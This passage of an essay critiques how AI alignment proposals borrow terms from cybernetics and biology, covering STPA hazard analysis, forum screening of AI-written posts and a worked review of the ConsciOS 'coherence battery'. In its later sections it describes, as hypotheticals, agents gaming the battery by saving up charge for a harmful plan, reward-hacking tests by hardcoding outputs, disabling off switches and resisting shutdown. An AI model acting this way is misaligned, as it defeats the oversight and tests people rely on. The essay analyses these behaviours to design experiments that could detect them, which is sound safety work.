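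STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. After matching them, Sulaman and colleagues counted 30 different hazards. Their diagram shows 13 found by both methods, 9 by STPA alone and 8 by FMEA alone, but their detailed list gives 11, 11 and 8. The counts seem to differ because two broad STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so the 11 shared hazards on STPA's list correspond to 13 on FMEA's.

By either count, STPA missed eight hazards, more than a quarter of the total. One was that the brakes might fail to switch from automatic to manual. This hazard had the highest FMEA score in the study, 80 out of a possible 125, calculated by multiplying ratings for severity, probability and detectability. FMEA missed three ways in which the car might brake when it didn't need to. STPA gave fuller explanations of causes, especially missing or delayed signals, but it has no step for ranking hazards. Neither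 method found any hazard due to human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but a driver has to respond to its warnings.

Only one person applied each method, so we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had five years in research. By their rough estimate, the two analyses took about the same time, which doesn't support the claim that STPA takes much less effort.

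*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) had more participants, 21 students whom the researchers trained in tutorials. STPA was the most effective method for identifying software safety requirements, followed by FMEA and then fault trees, but STPA also took the most time. These results support the claim that STPA finds more, at least for beginners, and again contradict the claim about cost.

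Counting hazards rewards long lists, so some researchers compare each method's results with an expert's analysis. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods this way on an imaginary workplace. STPA identified the largest share of the risks in the expert's analysis and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. As in the car study, only one analyst used each method. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme tested three methods for investigating accidents after they happen, including one based on Leveson's accident model, and judged that none agreed well enough with an expert's analysis. Evidence also suggests that STPA results are only weakly to moderately consistent when the same person repeats the analysis.

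None of these comparisons measured whether systems designed with STPA have fewer accidents. The closest evidence is Leveson and Thomas's statement that only STPA found the causes of some past accidents that the analysts didn't know about. This would be impressive if the analysts had no hints, but the handbook gives no details and refers readers to workshop presentations. Engineers use the method anyway. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found six studies that used STPA and 11 that used fault trees.

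### STPA applied to AI

In STPA, analysts derive their questions from a diagram of the system they are studying, rather than from an ordinary checklist that is the same for every system. How much this adds depends on how they use the answers.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) analyses how clinicians use AI systems that help with diagnosis. The first hazard it lists is that a clinician relies too heavily on the AI, and the matching constraint is that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on it. A checklist could have said the same, and the constraint doesn't specify how much reliance is too much. The analysis also leaves out faults in the data and the algorithm. However, the paper does propose a measurable sign that an explanation of the AI's diagnosis may be unreliable, which is that different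 explanation techniques disagree.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) produced rules that a computer can check. In their example, a user adds a private medical appointment to a calendar, where it clashes with a meeting. An AI agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment when it emails a colleague about the change. There is no attacker, and the calendar and email tools both work as designed. Using steps adapted from STPA, Doshi and colleagues derived the requirement that such emails must not include private information. They then made it precise by specifying that an event's details are private from anyone not attending it, and that no email may contain information that is private from its recipient.

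Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a program that can check every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This goes well beyond a checklist, but the guarantee comes from the formal checking. STPA helped decide what to check. The guarantee applies only to a model of one small agent and depends on correct privacy labels. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent.

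*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a software tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The hazards include unlogged calls to the language model and reports emailed with known errors still in them. The analysis led to 29 principles, each tied to the specific place in the code that enforces it. A reviewer can therefore check whether the tool follows them, though following them doesn't guarantee good analyses.

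In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a whole organisation, a generic AI company whose engineers write code with an AI agent. They relied on documents published by real companies. The documents named no owner for four responsibilities, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict the AI. They gave someone the authority to widen the use of an AI system, but named nobody who could narrow it. Using STPA, the researchers also identified ways in which an order to stop the AI could come too late, for example because approval was slow or a warning was waiting in a queue.

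These findings are specific enough for a company to check. Tests of the AI model alone wouldn't reveal them, because they concern the people and procedures around it. But Carlucci and colleagues warn that a responsibility missing from public documents may still be assigned to someone inside the company. They expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They didn't rank the hazards because they had no data on how often each occurs, and they haven't confirmed that any occur in practice.

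### Which terms the method needs

Leveson and Thomas call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact. This explains why analysts begin with losses to the whole system instead of a list of parts. But no step requires analysts to identify or measure emergence, and we could replace the term with "safety depends on how the parts work together" without changing the procedure. In the handbook, they also recommend Ashby's 1956 book for historical interest, but no step uses his law of requisite variety.

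The control structure is different because the analysis needs it, even if we call it "a diagram of who gives orders and who receives reports". The analysts get their list of commands from this diagram, and in the dose example it shows that the AI never learns what dose the patient received. A diagram that showed only which parts are connected would be less useful, because it wouldn't distinguish commands from feedback.

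### Hazards and goals

STPA organises the search for hazards, but it provides no way to make an AI model's goals safe. Suppose developers trained the dose system to shorten hospital stays, and it learned to recommend high doses that get patients home sooner but damage their kidneys months later. If the analysts thought of this, they could record it as a causal scenario and add a constraint that the AI must take long-term harm into account. But STPA includes no method for training a model to meet that constraint, or for checking whether the training worked. The analysts could still use STPA to design protections around the model, such as a maximum dose and kidney tests after patients go home.

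These protections depend on feedback, which an AI system might learn to manipulate. For security, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to ask how an adversary could block or fake each signal. Analysts could ask the same about the AI, but they would need research on the model to learn what it can fake and whether it is likely to try.

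## What separated the productive cases from the empty ones

STPA helps engineers find hazards, and Turing's equations led biologists to experiments on fish and mice. Entelechy led to nothing similar, and most of the other borrowed ideas fall in between. The table shows what one borrowed term from each of the eight cases turned into.

| Borrowed term | What it became | What it ruled out | Better than a plain method? | Bearing on alignment |
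|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoos laying eggs in other birds' nests | An evolution strategy from 1981 with small additions | Poor results on test problems | It did well, but a modern evolution strategy did best | None |
| Variety | Outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses | Holding 12 disturbances to fewer than four outcomes with three responses | Doesn't apply to a theorem | Little, since one off switch can cover many disturbances |
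| Autopoiesis, in RECLAIM | Energy for predicting data with few active nodes | Networks that never grow, runs with no food chain | Unknown, as it is only a design | None, since the energy rule has no term for harm or intent |
| Homeostatic drive | Reward for moving towards set points | Endless reward from getting hungry and eating again | Apparently not: one-off rewards for useful steps did about as well | Some, but agents could still tamper with their needs |
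| Free energy, in the traffic gatekeeper | Average loss over simulated futures | As many crashes with gatekeepers as without | It beat two fixed driving styles for part of the run | Little, since the cars couldn't learn to fool it |
| Morphogens | An activator and an inhibitor that spread at different rates | Patterns when both spread equally fast | It predicted new stripes, which entelechy could not | None |
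| A network's "body plan" | 16 measurements per token during training | Treating every space in a run of spaces alike | Unknown: no comparison with simpler signals | Not yet: it revealed counting, not deception |
| Control structure | A diagram of commands and feedback, with four questions per command | The idea that accidents always involve a broken part | It found more software requirements than two older methods, but took longer | Yes for the procedures around an AI model, no for its goals |

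Each of the eight terms became a formula, a measurement or a procedure that ruled something out. This partly reflects the choice of examples, since entelechy and ingression would have left the second column blank. A definite term is valuable because other people can use it to prove its author wrong, which nobody could have done with Driesch's entelechy. McMullin found that the published account of the simulated cell lacked a rule, and Kůdela found that the grey wolf optimiser favours answers near zero.

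But a clearly defined term can still have nothing to do with AI safety. Only the homeostatic rewards and STPA had a tested part that was very relevant to alignment, and each addressed a limited piece of the problem.

### Why one test isn't enough

The traffic gatekeeper passes the translation test easily, because its designers say that their formula reduces to a standard measure of expected loss. They also simulated it carefully. But the proposal's most important safety claim was that an AI can't learn to exploit human preferences it can't see, and the simulation couldn't test this because its cars never learn.

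Ashby's law is true and rules out a great deal, but it doesn't show that people can't supervise AI agents. RECLAIM's six predictions also rule things out, and all six could come true of a population that did nothing anyone wanted.

Cuckoo search does well against most competitors, but translating it into standard terms shows that evolution strategies deserve the credit. Skipping the translation causes problems even when an algorithm works. In *Lessons from the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary*, Campelo and Aranha, who had catalogued over 260 metaphor-based optimisers by late 2021, note that a bird throwing a cuckoo's egg out of its nest and a bee scouting for food can both stand for generating a new random solution when the search has stalled. Someone who improves the bee version may never learn that the improvement also works for the cuckoo version. Campelo and Aranha also criticise papers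 that compare a new mammal-based algorithm only with other mammal-based algorithms, because the new one can then win without being tested against a good algorithm.

Relevance isn't enough either. Masumori and Ikegami's experiments concerned self-preservation, which matters a great deal for alignment, but they counted so many behaviours as survival-oriented that few results could have contradicted their claims. Choosing an important subject is also easily mistaken for relevance. Campelo and Aranha summarise one published paper's argument like this: Covid-19 is overloading hospitals, people must contain it, and therefore we need an efficient optimisation algorithm.

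The four tests fit these cases partly because the tests came from them. A fairer trial would have several readers separately apply the tests to older proposals whose outcomes they didn't know, then compare their judgments with each other and with those outcomes.

### Faults that keep coming back

Writers often cite a theorem by its title, which can suggest more than the proof shows. The proof of "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" shows only that the simplest optimal regulator's response depends on nothing but the system's state. It doesn't show how well a supervisor has to understand an AI, though the title suggests it does. A quick check is to apply the theorem to a trivial case that meets its conditions. An off switch that nobody ever turns on meets them, so any conclusion that is false for the switch doesn't follow from the theorem. The same check works on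 the theorem that simulated annealing always finds the best solution given unlimited time, because picking solutions at random also does so when there are finitely many.

Sometimes a term changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion. "Markov blanket" may start as a fact about probabilities and end as the boundary of a living agent. Calling RECLAIM's units "autopoietic" suggests that they build themselves, which they don't. Readers can catch this by replacing the term with its definition wherever it appears. The Markov blanket argument would then say that a variable which makes two others independent must be the edge of an agent, which few people would accept.

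Another fault is to remove the goal and call the result aligned. Zare argues that RECLAIM's units can't game human intentions because their energy rule doesn't refer to any. That isn't enough for alignment, since a river can't game human intentions either and can still flood a town. People want an AI system to do things for them, so a proposal has to specify how their wishes will affect what the system does.

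The most common fault may be comparing AI with organisms while leaving out cancer, parasites and predators. A tapeworm regulates itself, produces its own parts and boundary, and depends on its host for all its food, and roughly the same is true of a tumour. So neither self-maintenance nor dependence can be what makes some living things good for others. Healthy cells in a body do cooperate, but anyone arguing from their cooperation has to identify what healthy cells have that cancer cells lack, then show that the AI has it.

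Parasites also suggest what could go wrong. A reed warbler feeds whatever begs in its nest, including a cuckoo chick. Gauthier's proposal would have an AI respond to signs of human distress, so a person who could fake distress might be able to steer it. The comparison with healthy tissue doesn't bring this problem to mind.

### The case against strict tests

Four strict tests could easily have ruled out some good ideas. Geneticists were explaining inheritance by "genes" decades before anyone knew what a gene was made of. *The Theory of the Gene* (Morgan, 1917) lists their critics' complaints: that the gene was a kind of symbolism, that it merely restated the facts and then juggled numbers, and that it missed the organism as a whole. Much of that list could also be a criticism of the free energy principle, yet the gene turned out to be one of the best ideas in biology.

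Even in the 1950s it had no settled definition. Francis Crick thought that progress would have stalled if he and James Watson had worried about defining it, according to a book review quoted in *The Virtue of Vagueness*. "In research the front line is almost always in a fog," Crick wrote. Sometimes a term can't be defined until experiments have been done. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that philosophers can't settle what "neural representation" means by analysis alone, because that also takes research on the brain.

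The philosopher Richard Boyd defended scientific metaphors in *Metaphor and theory change*, published in 1979 and again in 1993. He begins with Max Black's view that a metaphor usually doesn't convey a definite list of similarities. If Black is right, a good metaphor can fail the translation test because there is nothing definite yet to translate it into.

*Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 1992) explains Boyd's view that some such metaphors are part of a theory while scientists are still working out what its terms refer to. Psychologists who call thinking "information processing" suppose that it resembles computing in important ways, which they then have to identify through research. They can't be expected to give a literal definition first, because it depends on the results of that research. Replying to Boyd in *Metaphorical imprecision and the "top-down" research strategy*,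 Pylyshyn (1993) also sees a use for imprecision, provided that it concerns what a term refers to and not the logic.

Imre Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968) argues that a refutation alone isn't a sufficient reason to discard a theory. The orbit of Mercury conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, but physicists gave it up only once they had Einstein's. Lakatos preferred to judge a research programme, a series of theories with a common core, by its progress over time. A progressive programme keeps making unexpected predictions, some of which come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back decades later. A degenerating programme makes no new predictions, or only false ones.

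A degenerating programme can also recover. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives an example. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity couldn't explain. Urbach misjudged the programme even with Lakatos's help, and a reader applying the four questions can make the same mistake.

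Enactivists, who trace the mind to how an organism keeps itself alive, have a more basic complaint. *Information Processing Models Don't Explain Autonomy?* (2010) quotes Thompson and Stapleton's objection that models which describe a mind by its inputs and outputs don't explain how it sustains its own identity. Richmond, Bowen and colleagues point out in *Imposing vs finding unity* that some neuroscience in the related tradition of embodied cognition openly rejects explanation by mechanism, that is, by where a system's parts are and how they interact. A critic who demands a mechanism is therefore assuming that explanations need one, which is the point in dispute.

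Meyer and Brancazio (2022), in *Putting down the revolt*, describe a similar standoff over how people understand each other. One side holds that we infer other people's hidden beliefs, and the other that we mostly perceive their minds directly as we interact. Each explanation succeeds by its own standards, and Meyer and Brancazio find no reason to prefer either one except a prior commitment to it.

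### Exploring an idea and relying on it

Ideas like these deserve a hearing, but deciding to explore an idea is different from deciding to rely on it for safety. Suppose a laboratory has 20 unrelated ideas, each with a 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Exploring all 20 may therefore be an excellent use of the laboratory's time, even though relying on any one of them would be a mistake 95% of the time.

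Exploring an idea doesn't require much evidence. The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream of a snake eating its own tail inspired his ring-shaped structure for benzene. As Campelo and Aranha note, chemists don't describe molecules in terms of snake anatomy, and nobody needed evidence about snakes to check the ring. Boyd sets a higher standard for a metaphor that is meant to stay in the theory, requiring good reason to expect an important likeness. If no such likeness is found, as with "vital force", the term refers to nothing.

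An idea worth exploring must also make definite predictions, even if its central term is vague. The gene hypothesis did so in 1917. It predicted that if a breeder crossed yellow, round peas with green, wrinkled ones, each trait would appear in the second generation in a ratio of three to one. If the traits were independent, 9/16 of the peas would be yellow and round, 3/16 yellow and wrinkled, 3/16 green and round, and 1/16 green and wrinkled. Morgan argued that such predictions would justify the hypothesis even if geneticists knew nothing else about genes. The hypothesis would have passed the exclusion test because its predictions were precise, even though it didn't specify what genes were made of.

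Morgan also accepted the best criticism, that "by assuming enough genetic factors you can explain anything", and called this the greatest danger of the method. He answered that geneticists must establish each new gene with the same kind of evidence as the old ones. When unexpectedly pale eyes appeared among some fruit flies, Calvin Bridges isolated the flies and showed that the difference was inherited in the same way as other genes, rather than just proposing another gene.

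Lakatos's work on geometry shows how a vague concept can become either precise or empty. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians conjectured that the same sum gives 2 for every polyhedron (a solid with flat faces) before they had defined the term carefully. But a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One response is to work out which solids obey the formula and why. Another is to declare that anything that breaks it isn't a polyhedron, so the conjecture can never fail. A defender of an alignment proposal who says that a misbehaving AI wasn't yet recursively coherent enough is giving the second response.

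Over time, exploring an idea should teach researchers more about the thing it proposes, as well as produce successful predictions. Physicists once treated heat as a fluid called caloric. Cummiskey points out that the theory did well in experiments on heat transfer, but that nobody managed to learn more about the fluid itself, which turned out not to exist. The goals of cells are open to the same doubt. Levin's group has found striking things by looking for such goals, and its case would be stronger if it could also find out more about what a cell's goal is.

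None of the four tests demands a mechanism. If one did, the enactivists' complaint against it would succeed. Morgan had no mechanism for how a gene produces an eye colour, and analysts can use STPA without knowing how an AI model works inside. The tests require a result that both sides would recognise. People who disagree about what a mind is can still count how often a household robot's owner rejects its solutions. The bigger problem is a shortage of results. Crippen, in *Enactivism* (2026), finds that enactivism fares better by Lakatos's standard than by Popper's, but struggles to produce new predictions and sometimes rules out the alternatives by definition.

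Relying on an idea means releasing an AI system, or giving it more freedom, in the belief that the idea makes it safe. If the belief is wrong, the people who get hurt may have had no say in the decision. Turing's theory could go 60 years without good evidence because nobody's safety depended on it. The chance that later research will prove a proposal right doesn't help someone who has to decide this week whether to release a system.

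All four tests apply to this decision, though slightly differently than they do to a judgement of originality. The translation has to be clear enough for two engineers to build the same thing, but the method needn't be new. A bridge designer can reasonably use cuckoo search, for example, because evolution strategies work. Developers should also decide in advance what result would count as failure, compare the method with a plain one on the kind of system they mean to release, and measure the behaviour they are worried about. If the argument depends on a theorem, they need evidence that the system meets its assumptions.

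Some proposals make claims as confident as if they were ready to be relied on, but their evidence only justifies exploring them. Zare calls gaming human intent "structurally impossible" in a system that exists only as a design. Telukunta and colleagues would block deployments based on an inequality, though two auditors could count its main quantity differently. Even STPA lacks evidence that it reduces accidents. It is still reasonable to use because finding extra hazards seldom makes a system more dangerous. But it can miss hazards that an older method finds, so relying on it alone would be unwise.

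Homeostatic rewards are worth exploring now. Before relying on them, a developer could train two versions of a capable agent, one with set points and one with an ordinary cap on reward. Both versions should have chances to reset their own needs, to write a second program without any needs, and to disable their off switch. If the capped version misbehaves just as rarely, the set points have added nothing. Even a perfect record could mislead, because an agent that misbehaves in one run out of 100 has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test runs without an incident. If customers ran that agent a million times a day, it would misbehave about 10,000 times.

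## Reading a new proposal: a worked procedure

Applying all four tests in full to a long alignment proposal could take weeks, especially if the reader has to run the experiments. Most readers have less than an hour, so they need to do the quickest checks first and stop when a proposal fails one. A fixed order of questions also helps because technical wording can sway readers who can't check it.

### How wording affects readers

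In the first study of *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015), 280 students rated the profundity of ten grammatical sentences built from random buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound", and about a quarter of the students averaged 3 or more. Nobody had meant anything by the sentences, so the students must have supplied any meaning themselves. Some may only have been polite, since the question invited them to look for depth.

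Genuine scientific terms can have a similar effect. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings, some good and some circular. They added an irrelevant remark about the brain to half of the explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, 81 people with no training in neuroscience rated the circular explanations at −0.73 on average without the remark and 0.16 with it. The remark made almost no difference to their ratings of the good explanations. Neuroscientists did not rate the circular explanations higher when the remark was included, and they rated the good ones lower. Other researchers replicated the main effect in 2015, and in a 2016 study irrelevant details from a more basic science also made explanations in other fields more appealing.

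In 2012, Kimmo Eriksson tested whether adding mathematics makes research seem better. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research summaries, one of which included an added equation that made no sense in context. Among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 62% preferred the summary with the equation, compared with 46% of those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Because the study used only two summaries, it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

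In Weisberg's and Eriksson's experiments, people who knew the relevant field resisted the irrelevant material. But when a proposal combines control theory, biology and machine learning, almost every reader will be outside their own field for part of the argument.

### Screening on forums

Forums that discuss AI safety now receive many posts written partly or wholly by language models. One daily reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users discuss how to do the most good, complained of 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them long, AI-generated and by brand-new users. Reading 15 posts at ten minutes each would take two and a half hours. Another user pointed out that posts used to take much longer to write than to read, so readers could assume the author had put in some effort, but now they can't.

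The forum first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some who had used it only for research disclosed this unnecessarily, while others claimed to have substantially edited text that they had barely changed. Since July 2026 the forum has used a detection program called Pangram to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and leaves readers to decide how to respond to the labels.

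LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, is stricter. Its moderators review every new user's first submission. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that they publish rejected submissions, usually with a reason, so that anyone can check their judgement. Common reasons include muddled reasoning and ignoring earlier discussion of the topic. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text.

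The site's 2026 announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, extends the rules to established users. They must put AI-written text in labelled blocks, and software rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled AI writing. They can still use AI for research if they write the words themselves. The moderators argue that readers treat a post as testimony, so "I didn't write that sentence" is a bad answer when someone asks why the author is so confident of a claim. The researcher Neel Nanda objected that he dictates his posts, has an AI model turn the dictation into prose and then edits the result. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that their detector had scored them zero.

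These rules save readers' time, but a post's ideas can be good or bad whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a guide for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help, makes the same point. It lists warning signs, including praise from the chatbot, a mixture of several fields, and words such as "recursive", "emergent" and "coherence". It recommends three steps. The first is to show the work to a different AI model without saying whose it is, after deciding how much weight to give the answer. The second is to state a measurable hypothesis, publish a prediction and run an experiment that could refute it. The third is to write the shortest possible account and ask for feedback.

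The first step depends on AI models being good judges, and the evidence for that is mixed. One person tried the guide's prompt on an essay about ageing that they described as "crank-flavored". Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it as valid "to a very large extent", while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity and 2 out of 10 for novelty. Someone also asked GPT-5 Pro to compare a long AI-written text with several well-known essays, and it ranked the AI-written text first. A prompt that asked for help filtering out cranks produced the opposite verdict. These are anecdotes about 2025 models, but they suggest that the wording of a request can affect the verdict as much as the work itself does.

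A researcher could test whether technical wording sways AI reviewers by writing each of 50 proposals in two versions, one in borrowed terms and one in plain ones, and having a fresh copy of the same model score each version. If the scores differed consistently, the wording would be responsible, because nothing else had changed.

### Five steps, cheapest first

1. Find the safety claim, which is the sentence that explains why the system would do what people intend. If there isn't one, the text may be interesting, but it isn't an alignment proposal.
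2. Restate the claim without the borrowed terms, replacing each with the definition that the proposal gives. Where there is no definition, leave a gap.
3. Ask what someone would measure, and what result the claim excludes.
4. Name the plainest method that uses the same information.
5. Design the cheapest experiment that could fail, and decide beforehand what would count as failure.

The first three steps require only the text and perhaps half an hour. The fourth requires some knowledge of machine learning, or a friend who has it. The fifth can range from a page of arithmetic to months of work, so it makes sense to start with the arithmetic.

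The second step is best done in writing. A reader who does it mentally can easily fill a gap in the proposal with a sensible idea of their own and then credit the proposal for it. Charitable reading is useful later, when the reader is looking for the best experiment.

### Stafford Beer's Viable System Model

A preprint that LessWrong rejected is a good test of the procedure. It builds on the Viable System Model of Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to organisations. Beer called a system viable if it can maintain a separate existence in a changing environment, and held that every viable system performs five functions. Kant (2025), in *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, summarises them as operations, coordination, present optimisation, future planning and ultimate policy.

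In a chain of bakeries, for example, the shops that bake and sell bread are System 1. System 2 is the timetable that stops two shops from booking the same van. System 3 is the manager who divides this week's flour and staff among the shops. System 4 is whoever studies new competitors and changing tastes. System 5 is the owner, who decides what kind of business it is and settles conflicts between this week's needs and next year's. The model is recursive, so each shop should have the same five functions on a smaller scale. *The Viable System Model and Multi-Scale Agency* extends this pattern to parts of a single mind.

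These are functions rather than departments, and *TB871*, a set of study notes on the model, points out that one person in a small organisation may perform several of them. This makes the model flexible but also hard to refute. If a bakery survives, we can always find someone there who was thinking about the future, which is System 4's function, and if it closes, we can say that its System 4 was too weak. A researcher could avoid this problem by rating the five functions in 100 young companies before seeing which ones survive.

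Beer's most famous project was Cybersyn, which he began in 1971 for Salvador Allende's government in Chile. The government was taking over large parts of industry and needed to know what was happening in the factories. Beer's team connected factories to the capital by telex, a network of machines that send typed messages. They also wrote software to detect unusual changes in production figures, started work on a simulator of the economy, and built a prototype control room. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where goods were short and which roads and trucks were available. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

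Cybersyn showed that a government with few computers could quickly build a network useful in an emergency. It didn't show that an economy can be run on Beer's model, because the full system never went into regular use and nobody compared it with a plain alternative. The telex network was the part that helped during the strike, and officials could have used it in the same way without the five systems. The coup doesn't count against the model, since a better control room would hardly have stopped it.

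Kant suggests using the computer game Factorio, in which players build automated factories, to get measurements from Beer's model. A researcher could give an AI agent a production target, then change the target or damage the factory and measure how well production recovers. An agent that had optimised only for the first target should do badly. This would test how well an agent balances Systems 3 and 4, but a badly aligned agent could also have that skill.

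### The safety battery

*ConsciOS* (2025) is a preprint by a systems engineer who wanted to replace "pure reward maximization" with "viability maximization". LessWrong's moderators rejected the post that introduced it, citing insufficient quality and "potential yellow flags". The site also rejected two other posts about the same design, one of them automatically.

The safety claim is in one of those posts, *Proposal*, which describes an agent that is "structurally incapable of executing complex, covert plans" when its internal state doesn't "resonate with its safety priors". This is a definite claim about something that matters for alignment, so the proposal passes the first step.

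To restate the claim, we need to know what the parts do. The agent has three controllers. The lowest acts from moment to moment (Beer's Systems 1 to 3), the middle one chooses between plans (System 4), and the highest holds fixed rules that the others can't change (System 5). "Coherence" is how closely the agent's behaviour matches what those rules predict. The middle controller scores each plan by expected usefulness, coherence and cost, so the agent still pursues something like reward.

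*Exploring Time-Integrated Coherence as a Safety Budget*, the other rejected post, explains the main mechanism most clearly, comparing it to a battery. Following the rules charges the battery, and deviating from them drains it. Complex plans also drain it, so an agent with an empty battery can only do simple things. In ordinary terms, an agent may carry out a complex plan only if it has mostly kept to certain rules so far.

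That sentence uses no cybernetics, and the engineer's revisions suggest that the design doesn't need much. According to the notes to *ConsciOS*, the fourth version replaced "internal metaphors" with standard terms from control theory and left the mathematics unchanged. Beer's model contributes mainly the three layers, which already exist in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one part of an agent sets goals for another. The third version, *ConsciOS v1.0* (2025), added a table comparing the two approaches. One important difference from Beer's System 5 is that the highest controller's rules are permanent, whereas a bakery's owner can change the policy when circumstances change.

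The third step is to ask what the claim excludes. It excludes a complex plan by an agent with an empty battery, but the program already forbids that, so observing one would only reveal a bug. The more interesting claim is that the battery prevents covert plans in practice, and simple arithmetic gives a reason for doubt. If each well-behaved step adds one unit of charge and a complex plan uses 20, an agent could behave well for 20 steps, carry out a harmful plan on the 21st, and start again. In 210 steps it would carry out ten such plans. This is far fewer than 210, but even one may do serious harm if the plan is to delete a hospital's records.

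The rule also restricts complexity, which is different from harm. Cheating on a programming task is often simpler than solving it honestly. Writing a program that sorts any list takes some thought, but if the agent knows the test uses the list 3, 1, 2, it can write a program that always prints 1, 2, 3. The rule might therefore push an agent with an empty battery towards cheating.

The result then depends on whether the coherence score detects the cheat. If it does, an engineer could block the action directly, but otherwise the cheat barely drains the battery. *ConsciOS v1.0* acknowledges in its notes that an agent could be "coherent but evil" and that the design needs ethical constraints. That leaves the original problem of writing those constraints and measuring whether the agent obeys them.

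The battery might still be useful even if the score contains only weak evidence. Suppose honest steps score 1 on average and scheming steps score 0.8, with random variation of about 1 either way. A single step is almost no evidence of scheming. Over 100 steps, the totals differ by 20 on average, with random variation of about 10. Over 400 steps, the difference is 80 and the variation only 20, so scheming would be fairly easy to detect. A battery that adds up scores could therefore catch slow misbehaviour that a check on each step would miss.

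Factories have used running totals like this since the 1950s to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. The right baseline for the fourth step is therefore an ordinary agent with a penalty based on a running total of the same scores. The battery has to beat that baseline, because beating an unmonitored agent would show only that monitoring helps.

### An experiment that could fail

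"Viability" needs a definition before anyone can maximise it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* expresses a similar idea by requiring a system's state to stay inside a chosen region. For a programming agent, an engineer might require that at least 10% of its computing budget remain and that its predictions about test results be right at least 90% of the time. The agent's reward could be 1 for every step that meets both requirements and 0 otherwise. The agent would still be maximising reward, and because the reward is for survival, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

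By this definition, an agent that cheats is more viable on both measures than one that works honestly on a hard problem, because printing a memorised answer saves computing time and the agent can predict with near certainty that the test will pass. The engineer could add a third limit, such as "the program must also work on other lists", but that is just a direct measure of what people wanted. Alternatively, the agent could maximise ordinary reward while staying within the limits. Safety researchers already study this as constrained reinforcement learning, and it has the same difficulty with choosing limits.

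A fair experiment could use programming tasks with two sets of tests. The agent sees the first set and earns reward for passing it. The researchers keep the second set hidden and use it to find out whether the program really works. They would count a program as a cheat if it passed the visible tests by memorising answers or altering the tests. They would then train three versions of the same model on the same tasks:

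- one with reward alone
- one with reward minus a penalty based on a running total of coherence scores
- one with the battery, using the same scores

The researchers should compare how often each version cheats and how many tasks it really solves, because an agent that does nothing never cheats. They should spend equal effort tuning the penalty and the battery. With 1,000 tasks per version, a fall in cheating from 10% to 6% would be hard to attribute to chance, but with 100 tasks it could easily be luck. If the battery version cheated at least as often as the penalty version and solved no more tasks, the claim that the battery adds something would fail.

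They could also give the agent the same easy opportunity to cheat twice, once early in a run, when the battery is nearly empty, and again after 200 honest tasks. If the agent resists the first opportunity and takes the second, the battery has only delayed the cheating. The engineer raised this question in *Exploring Time-Integrated Coherence as a Safety Budget*, and was running simulations to see whether the mechanism prevents "coherent but misaligned" behaviour "or just delays it".

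The fifth version, *ConsciOS* (2026), proposes simulations and studies with human subjects, and describes its demonstration code as an illustration rather than evidence that the design works. That description is honest and suits an exploratory idea. The running total is worth testing in a small experiment. Nothing yet supports the claim that an agent would be "structurally incapable" of covert plans.

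### The cost of rejecting a good idea

Quick checks will sometimes reject good proposals. Suppose two of 100 submissions contain a good idea, and a full reading takes an hour. Reading them all would take 100 hours. If a ten-minute check of each one reduces the pile to 15, the total is about 32 hours. Saving 68 hours matters a lot to a volunteer, but if the check wrongly removes one of the two good submissions, the reader misses half of the good ideas.

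Those submissions also burden the people who wrote them. One person, who had been using AI to organise the reasoning for a theory in the style of early cybernetics, described finding eggsyntax's guide. The project matched its warning signs, and the author felt "crushed and humiliated". None of the experts the author contacted replied. The author did not want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good, and eventually decided to write a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to make a good-faith attempt to evaluate it.

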